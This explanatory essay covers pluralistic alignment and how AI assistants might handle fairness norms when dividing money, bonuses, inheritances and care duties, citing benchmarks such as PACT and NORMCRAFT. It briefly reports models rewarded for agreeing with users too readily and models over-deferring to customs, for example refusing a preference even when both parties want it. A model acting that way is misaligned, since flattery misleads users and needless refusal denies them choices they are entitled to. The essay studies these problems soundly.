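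Training many models is also expensive. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a cheaper method in which annotators share a few basic reward models and each has personal weights for combining them. If one basic model rewards proportional shares and another rewards covering people's bills, two annotators can differ only in how much weight they give each. This saves data, but the developer has to know which judgments came from the same person.

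### Three aims

These methods try to achieve different things. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic. Here is what each would mean for Ana and Ben, if people's first choices are 45 percent proportional, 30 percent equal and 25 percent need:

| Aim | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism: cover the range of reasonable views | Explains the case for 80/40, 60/60 and 30/90 in one answer |
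| Steerable pluralism: follow a specified view | Recommends 30/90 when someone asks it to divide by need |
| Distributional pluralism: match a population's proportions | Recommends 80/40 in 45% of its answers, 60/60 in 30% and 30/90 in 25% |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. An assistant with this aim needs to know which answers people find reasonable, and asking them to pick the one they prefer won't show that. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports on 107 prompts with three annotators each. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two annotators accepted more than one answer. If most people would accept both 80/40 and 60/60, a dataset that records only the answer each person prefers makes them look more divided than they are.

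Wu and Bodhwani add that a model shouldn't get credit just for listing more views. They suggest measuring both the fraction of supported views that the answer includes and the fraction of the answer's views that people support. If people support 80/40, 60/60 and 30/90, and an assistant offers 80/40, 60/60 and 110/10, it scores two thirds on both measures. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, where an assistant presents a fringe view as if it had as much support as the others.

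A steerable model should be judged by how faithfully it follows the requested view. Models can exaggerate the differences between groups, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether naming a group moves the answer closer to what people in that group have said.

They organize the research by these three aims and by whose preferences a model should represent: a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. Of the 70 works they reviewed up to October 2026, 29 were specific enough to classify. Several studied how to follow a country's views or match the proportions in which people hold them. None of those that tried to cover the range of reasonable views did so for a particular country or subgroup. A developer who wants to know which splits people in India consider reasonable, rather than which one they prefer, will find little research to build on.

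### Survey answers and advice

A model that simulates a survey should match the proportions of people who favor each split. A researcher who runs the simulation 1,000 times wants about 450 answers for 80/40, 300 for 60/60 and 250 for 30/90. An assistant that recommends 60/60 in 99.5 percent of its answers would wrongly suggest that almost everyone favors equal shares.

A simulation can also match the proportions closely and still lose a minority view. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a group's members choose three answers 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, while a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The prediction misplaces only 10 percentage points, but it leaves out a view that one person in ten holds.

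Ana and Ben, however, need advice about one division. If an assistant matched the population's proportions, its recommendation would depend partly on chance. If they each asked in a separate conversation, the chance that they would get the same recommendation would be 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25², or about 36 percent. The other 64 percent of the time, they would get different recommendations for the same facts. Ana might hear 80/40 while Ben hears 30/90, and each could say that the assistant agreed with them.

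Matching proportions also means repeating harmful views that are popular. If 60 percent of a population thought sons should inherit twice as much as daughters, an assistant that matched them would recommend this to 60 percent of families who asked. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by limiting the answers to reasonable ones. Halpern and colleagues likewise say that a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested questions, where mirroring the population isn't the goal.

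Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an assistant giving advice should cover the range of reasonable views. Ana and Ben would then get the same three options in every conversation, so neither could claim that the assistant had taken their side.

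## Should an assistant follow its user's allocation norm?

After hearing the case for 80/40, 60/60 and 30/90, Ana may still want to know which split to propose to Ben. An assistant could work out which rule she believes in, or which is usual where she lives, and apply it. Whether it should do so depends a lot on whether Ben would apply the same rule.

### Reasons to adapt

Suppose Ana and Ben are siblings who both believe that family money should go to whoever has more bills to pay. It is their money, and an assistant that keeps steering them toward an 80/40 split replaces their opinion with its developer's on a matter that affects nobody else.

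Advice that ignores what people expect can also be bad. A manager whose staff all expect pay to follow results will have a hard time if she gives equal bonuses, however good the argument for equality. A sensible human adviser would ask what the staff expect before recommending anything.

An assistant that never adapts isn't neutral either, because it applies the same rule in every country it serves, and only a narrow majority of annotators may have favored that rule. In the earlier calculation, 55 percent of annotators favored a rule, and the trained assistant followed it in 88 percent of its answers.

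Each of these arguments is weaker when Ben disagrees with Ana. Respecting Ana doesn't give her authority over Ben's share. A proposal that suits her but infuriates him won't be useful to her for long. And an assistant can avoid spreading one culture's norm by explaining several rules, without adopting hers.

Ana's lawyer could take her side, probably without objection, because Ben can hire a lawyer too, and a judge can decide if the lawyers can't agree. But if Ana and Ben each use a chatbot, they have no judge to settle the disagreement.

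### Claiming 170 dollars out of 120

Suppose Ana believes in equity and Ben believes in need, and each asks a separate assistant, "How much should I get?" If each assistant adopts its user's rule, Ana claims 80 dollars and Ben claims 90, for a total of 170 dollars, 50 more than they have. Each rule divides exactly 120 dollars when it sets both shares, so neither assistant has miscalculated.

The table shows the total they would claim under each pair of rules.

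| | Ben claims by equity (40) | Ben claims by equality (60) | Ben claims by need (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana claims by equity (80) | 120 | 140 | 170 |
| Ana claims by equality (60) | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Ana claims by need (30) | 70 | 90 | 120 |

The claims add up to the total only when both people use the same rule. In the lower left, they fall short. Friends who followed the generous pattern that Leung and Bond found in China would claim 60 and 40 dollars, leaving 20 that each wants the other to have. The upper right, where the claims exceed the total, is more worrying, and self-interest makes it more likely. When European and African students divided their typing earnings, each group tended to favor the rule that paid it more.

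The obvious way out is for each person to give up half of the excess. If Ana claims a and Ben claims b, and together they claim more than 120, Ana gets

a − (a + b − 120) ÷ 2 = 60 + (a − b) ÷ 2

If she claims 80 dollars and Ben claims 90, she gets 55 and he gets 65. Each extra dollar she claims gets her another 50 cents, so if her assistant can find a rule that entitles her to 110, she gets 70. An assistant that accepts whatever norm its user professes therefore gives people a reason to profess convenient ones. If both of them learn to claim everything, they get 60 each, even though neither believed in an equal split.

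An assistant can reduce this problem by recommending how to split the whole amount, instead of only what Ana should claim, and by asking her to imagine the roles reversed. If Ben had done two thirds of the work and she had the large bills, would she still want to divide by work? If so, equity is her norm, but if she would switch to need, she is just picking the rule that pays her more. Developers may have to train models to do this, because people tend to give higher ratings to models that agree with them too readily.

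A role-reversal test won't protect Ben from a norm that Ana sincerely holds. She could pass it and still leave him 40 dollars short of his essential costs under a rule he never accepted.

### Local customs and personal wishes

If Ana doesn't mention a rule, the assistant might fall back on her country's customs, which she may not agree with. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) examines what language models do when a custom conflicts with what a person prefers.

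Their test, called PACT, has 318,720 short cases. In each, one person has to decide how to act, and a second person's country determines the local custom. For example, a guest at a meal in India could wait for the host to begin, as custom requires, or start while the food is still hot. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. The researchers took the customs from two existing collections and had GPT-4o write the competing preferences. They varied both people's country, age and gender, and which of them wanted to ignore the custom.

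Most of the cases in PACT are about etiquette, such as greetings, clothing and table manners. It is therefore evidence of how models weigh customs against wishes, but not of how they would split 120 dollars.

The six main models differed widely in how often they allowed the preference. In cases from one of the collections, Llama 3.1 8B allowed it 34 percent of the time, GPT-5.4-mini 28 percent and Mistral 7B less than 1 percent. Training the models to follow instructions made Llama allow preferences more often and Mistral less often.

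Borah and colleagues also tested larger models. When one person wanted to ignore the custom and the other cared about it, these models allowed the first person to ignore it only 2 percent of the time. When both wanted to ignore it, the models allowed it 26 percent of the time. The models were right to consider the other person, but it is hard to see why a host and guest who both want to start eating should usually wait. If models treated money the same way, they might still tell siblings who had agreed to divide it by work that families share by need.

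The kind of preference also mattered. On average, models allowed preferences about taste, style or identity 29.9 percent of the time, but those about comfort or habit only 18.5 percent. The stakes made little difference. Models allowed low-stakes preferences, such as using whichever hand is free, 24.4 percent of the time and high-stakes ones, such as those involving health or privacy, 23.5 percent.

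Country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender. The models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Llama allowed them most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

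Part of this gap may be reasonable, since the cases for different countries involve different customs, some more binding than others. But Borah and colleagues warn that the gap may also reflect stereotypes in the training data. If so, a woman in Dhaka who disagrees with a custom would get less support than a woman in Sydney who does, because of what the model associates with Bangladesh.

### People disagree most about their own country

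The researchers also put 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in five countries. For each scenario, participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. The table shows how often they chose the personal preference over the custom.

| Country | What I would do | What most people would consider appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42% | 30% |
| India | 24% | 19% |
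| United Kingdom | 24% | 22% |
| United States | 23% | 27% |
| South Africa | 34% | 41% |

Brazilians' willingness to ignore a custom exceeded the approval they expected from others, while South Africans' willingness fell short of it. Standard ratings of individualism wouldn't have predicted how often people chose the personal preference. Brazilians chose it most often and Americans least often, although Brazil has the lowest rating of the five countries and the United States the highest.

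Participants agreed with each other least when the scenario took place in their own country. Borah and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that people notice the variety within their own group and see outsiders in simpler terms. A developer who asks foreigners what Indians consider proper may therefore get a clear answer that Indians themselves would argue about. The models had almost the opposite tendency, allowing preferences least often when both people in the scenario came from the same country.

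The country where a scenario took place also predicted people's choices better than the country they came from. This makes sense, because a Brazilian visiting London may well follow British customs. So even when a local custom matters, Ana's nationality may be a poor clue to which custom applies.

An assistant's uncertainty may be a poor guide to when guessing its user's norm is risky. The models often gave the most common human answer, but their uncertainty was only weakly related to how much people disagreed about a scenario, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. Giving the models the participant's country, age and gender made some models' answers more like people's and others' less.

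### Writing the norm down

A developer might still want to give an assistant information about local customs, if only so that it can mention them. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model that reads the user's situation and lists the customs that seem to apply. An ordinary assistant then uses that list in its answer. When someone asks for advice about sunscreen, for instance, the answer might also cover what clothing is suitable locally.

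The researchers took 610 customs from PACT, covering 124 countries and regions, and left out the competing preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote scenes in which someone followed a custom, broke it, or was about to act. The new model learned to identify the custom from the scene.

NORMCRAFT helped assistants mention relevant norms. On a set of culturally sensitive questions, another AI model judged that a small Qwen model's answers included at least one of the expected norms 52 percent of the time on its own and 77 percent with NORMCRAFT. When two people scored answers to 50 of the questions, NORMCRAFT got 73 percent, while a model without the special training, given three examples in its prompt, got 75 percent. Most of the benefit may therefore come from writing down the norms before answering.

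For advice about fair shares, the main advantage of a list of norms is that Ana could read a norm and object to it, which she couldn't do with a preference hidden in a reward model's scores. If the list contains "siblings here usually divide earnings by need", the assistant can show her that sentence, and she can reply that her family doesn't do this.

But NORMCRAFT doesn't estimate how likely a norm is to be correct, and it has no method for settling conflicts between norms. For example, Ana's family might share by need while her profession pays by results. The scores measure only whether an answer reflects the expected norms, not whether the advice is good. The researchers warn that such a system could make a country look uniform or turn a common practice into an obligation. They recommend letting users explain their circumstances, contest a norm and decline advice based on it.

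### When the model makes the decision

Ana might tell her assistant to handle the money instead of asking it for advice. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) had 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rate all 11 ways of splitting £10 with a stranger in whole pounds. Half judged splits made by a person, and the other half judged splits made by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so they had a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

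The equal split got the highest rating in both groups. But people rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a model made them, including the equal split, whose rating was 0.20 points lower on a scale from −1 to 1. This suggests that some people object to delegating the decision, whatever the result. Ratings dropped more, on average, for splits that favored the person who had delegated than for those that favored the stranger.

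In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged people and models that rejected an offer in an ultimatum game. They considered it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. They also thought it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half the money if a model had made it, even though the person behind the model would lose money just the same.

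An assistant that turns down an unfair offer on Ana's behalf is therefore less likely to offend people than one that makes a selfish offer on her behalf. But both experiments took place in English-speaking countries, and nobody had worked for the money, so they don't show that people would want an assistant to ignore Ana's extra work.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

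The revised document has five core values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes. Most of them bear on Ana's question:

- Faithfulness to human intent means helping people pursue what matters to them, which is a reason to use Ana's rule.
- Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, which is a reason to consider Ben's bills. It also includes following relevant social and professional norms.
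- Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is a reason to explain the rules and let Ana decide.
- Harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, such as leaving Ben unable to pay his rent.

A new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. If Ana has already described how her family handles money, that description is better evidence of her norm than her country is, but it isn't evidence of Ben's.

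A case is difficult when these values favor different splits. For example, Ana's rule might favor 80/40, local custom 60/60, and Ben's circumstances 30/90. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes many of the spec's new examples for not teaching a model what to do in difficult cases, because several considerations already support the answers.

OpenAI's earlier post *our approach to the model spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can question it. For Ana and Ben, this would mean telling them which rule a recommendation follows. But the Model Spec describes an aim, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

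### Five policies

A developer has at least five options:

| Policy | What Ana hears | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one fixed norm | "Split it 60/60" | Ben hears the same thing | Everyone gets one culture's rule |
| Infer the norm from her country | The split most people there favor | Fits the majority without any questions | Misjudges everyone who disagrees with the majority |
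| Ask | "How do you know Ben, and did you agree on anything?" | Uses facts about this case | Takes time, and only Ana answers |
| Name the rules | "80/40 by work, 60/60 in equal parts, 30/90 by need" | Ana sees what each rule does to Ben | Ana still has to choose |
| Propose a procedure | "Choose a rule with Ben before either of you names an amount" | Ben gets a say | Ben has to cooperate |

Guessing the norm from a user's country can suit more users than applying a fixed norm. If 60 percent of a country favors one rule, the guess is right for 60 percent of users there, while a fixed norm that matches the minority view is right for at most 40 percent. But the guess is still wrong for 40 percent of users, and for two people picked at random from that country, it is wrong about at least one of them 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²).

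The mistakes may also fall mostly on the people the norm hurts. Suppose men and women are equally numerous, and 80 percent of men but only 40 percent of women think sons should inherit more. Overall, 60 percent of people agree with the norm, but an assistant that assumes its user agrees will be wrong for 20 percent of men and 60 percent of women.

A user's country is more useful for inferring facts, such as which inheritance law applies or whether the government pays for medicine. It can also suggest which rules are worth mentioning.

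Naming the rules doesn't stop Ana from choosing the one that pays her most, but she will at least know what her choice means for Ben. If she wants a definite answer, the assistant can give a conditional one, such as 80/40 if she and Ben are colleagues who agreed to nothing else. Listing every possible rule would be tedious and risk false balance.

A procedure for dividing money can favor one allocation norm over another. In "I cut, you choose," Ana divides the 120 dollars into two piles and Ben picks one. He will take the bigger pile, so she will make them equal, which is the same result as under the equality rule. Tossing a coin between 80/40 and 30/90 gives Ana 55 dollars on average, the same as splitting the excess did earlier, but whoever loses the toss gets 25 dollars less than under that split. A better procedure is to agree on a rule before the work starts, when neither knows who will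 do more. Even this helps little if Ana is Ben's boss and he can't safely say no.

### When is a question worth asking?

Let p be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, and r the chance that it will be right after asking. If a wrong recommendation costs L and a question costs c, asking is worthwhile when

(r − p) × L > c

| Right without asking (p) | Right after asking (r) | Ask if a mistake costs more than |
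|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 2.5 times the cost of the question |
| 60% | 90% | 3.3 times |
| 85% | 90% | 20 times |
| 95% | 100% | 20 times |

If a question takes Ana 30 seconds and she values her time at 24 dollars an hour, it costs her 20 cents. With the numbers in the second row, the assistant should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than about 67 cents. So it might as well guess when she is splitting the bill for two coffees, but it should ask when a mistake could damage a friendship.

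The assistant should also choose questions whose answers could change its advice. Asking how Ana knows Ben, who did what, and whether they had an agreement will often settle more than asking "Which theory of fairness do you hold?" That is a bad question because many people don't know, and those who do may pick the convenient answer. In the earlier example of 100 people, most of those who first recommended an equal split changed their minds once they knew the relationship and the record of the work.

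The formula counts only what Ana's answer can fix. However carefully she answers, the assistant has heard one side.

### A bonus, an inheritance and a mother who needs care

Suppose Carla manages Ana and Ben and has a bonus of 12,000 dollars to divide. The assistant should first ask whether she announced a rule. If she promised that bonuses would follow results, Ana should get 8,000 dollars in any country, because Ana worked on that understanding. If Carla made no promise, the assistant can name the possible rules and suggest contribution as a starting point. Guessing her preferred rule from her country would be risky, since Indian participants favored need in some cases and merit in others. Dividing by need also raises a privacy problem, because Ben may not want his manager to know his medical bills. A hardship fund open to all staff could help him without changing how the bonus is divided.

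An inheritance is harder because the person who asks may be the one who gains. Take the earlier inheritance of 120,000 dollars, where custom gives sons twice as much as daughters, and suppose Ben asks what is fair. If a will or a law fixes the shares, the assistant should explain that, and here it does need to know the country. If the siblings are free to choose, an assistant that inferred the custom would tell Ben to take 80,000 dollars. His sister Ana would get 20,000 dollars less than under an equal split, without having had a say. The assistant can ask Ben whether he has extra duties, such as supporting their mother, but it can't learn from him what Ana thinks. It should tell him what each rule would cost her and suggest that they decide together, with help from someone neither of them depends on.

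Caring for a parent means dividing a burden. Suppose Ana and Ben's mother needs 30 hours of care a week, and Ana has a job that takes 40 hours while Ben's takes 20. Here are two ways to treat them equally:

| Rule | Ana's hours of care | Ben's hours of care | Ana's total with her job | Ben's total with his job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours of care | 15 | 15 | 55 | 35 |
| Equal total hours | 5 | 25 | 45 | 45 |

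Someone who thinks in terms of equity might add that Ben owes more because he lives in their mother's house without paying rent. An assistant that relied on custom might assign most of the work to Ana because she is the daughter. The arrangement could last for years, so it is worth taking the time to ask several questions, including what their mother wants. Circumstances will also change, so the assistant could propose trying a schedule for a month and then reviewing it with all three of them.

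### One agent for several people

An AI agent can act as well as give advice. Suppose the 120 dollars arrives in a joint account that an agent manages for both Ana and Ben. The agent can't just follow its user's norm, because it has two users. OpenAI sets boundaries for its models, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. This ordering doesn't settle a dispute between Ana and Ben, because both are users.

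Guessing is even less reliable for larger groups. If 60 percent of people hold the majority view, the chance that everyone in a randomly chosen group holds it is 22 percent for three people and 8 percent for five. The agent should therefore get everyone to approve a rule before any money arrives, and keep a record that they can all check.

If Ana and Ben never approved a rule, the agent can still pay the part they don't dispute. Ana claims 80 dollars, so she accepts that Ben should get at least 40. Ben claims 90, so he accepts that Ana should get at least 30. The agent can pay out those amounts immediately and hold the other 50 dollars until they agree.

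Waiting favors Ana, because she has already covered her essential costs, while Ben is still 40 dollars short and may accept a bad deal to pay his rent on time. When they set up the agent, they should also agree on a deadline and on who will decide if they miss it.
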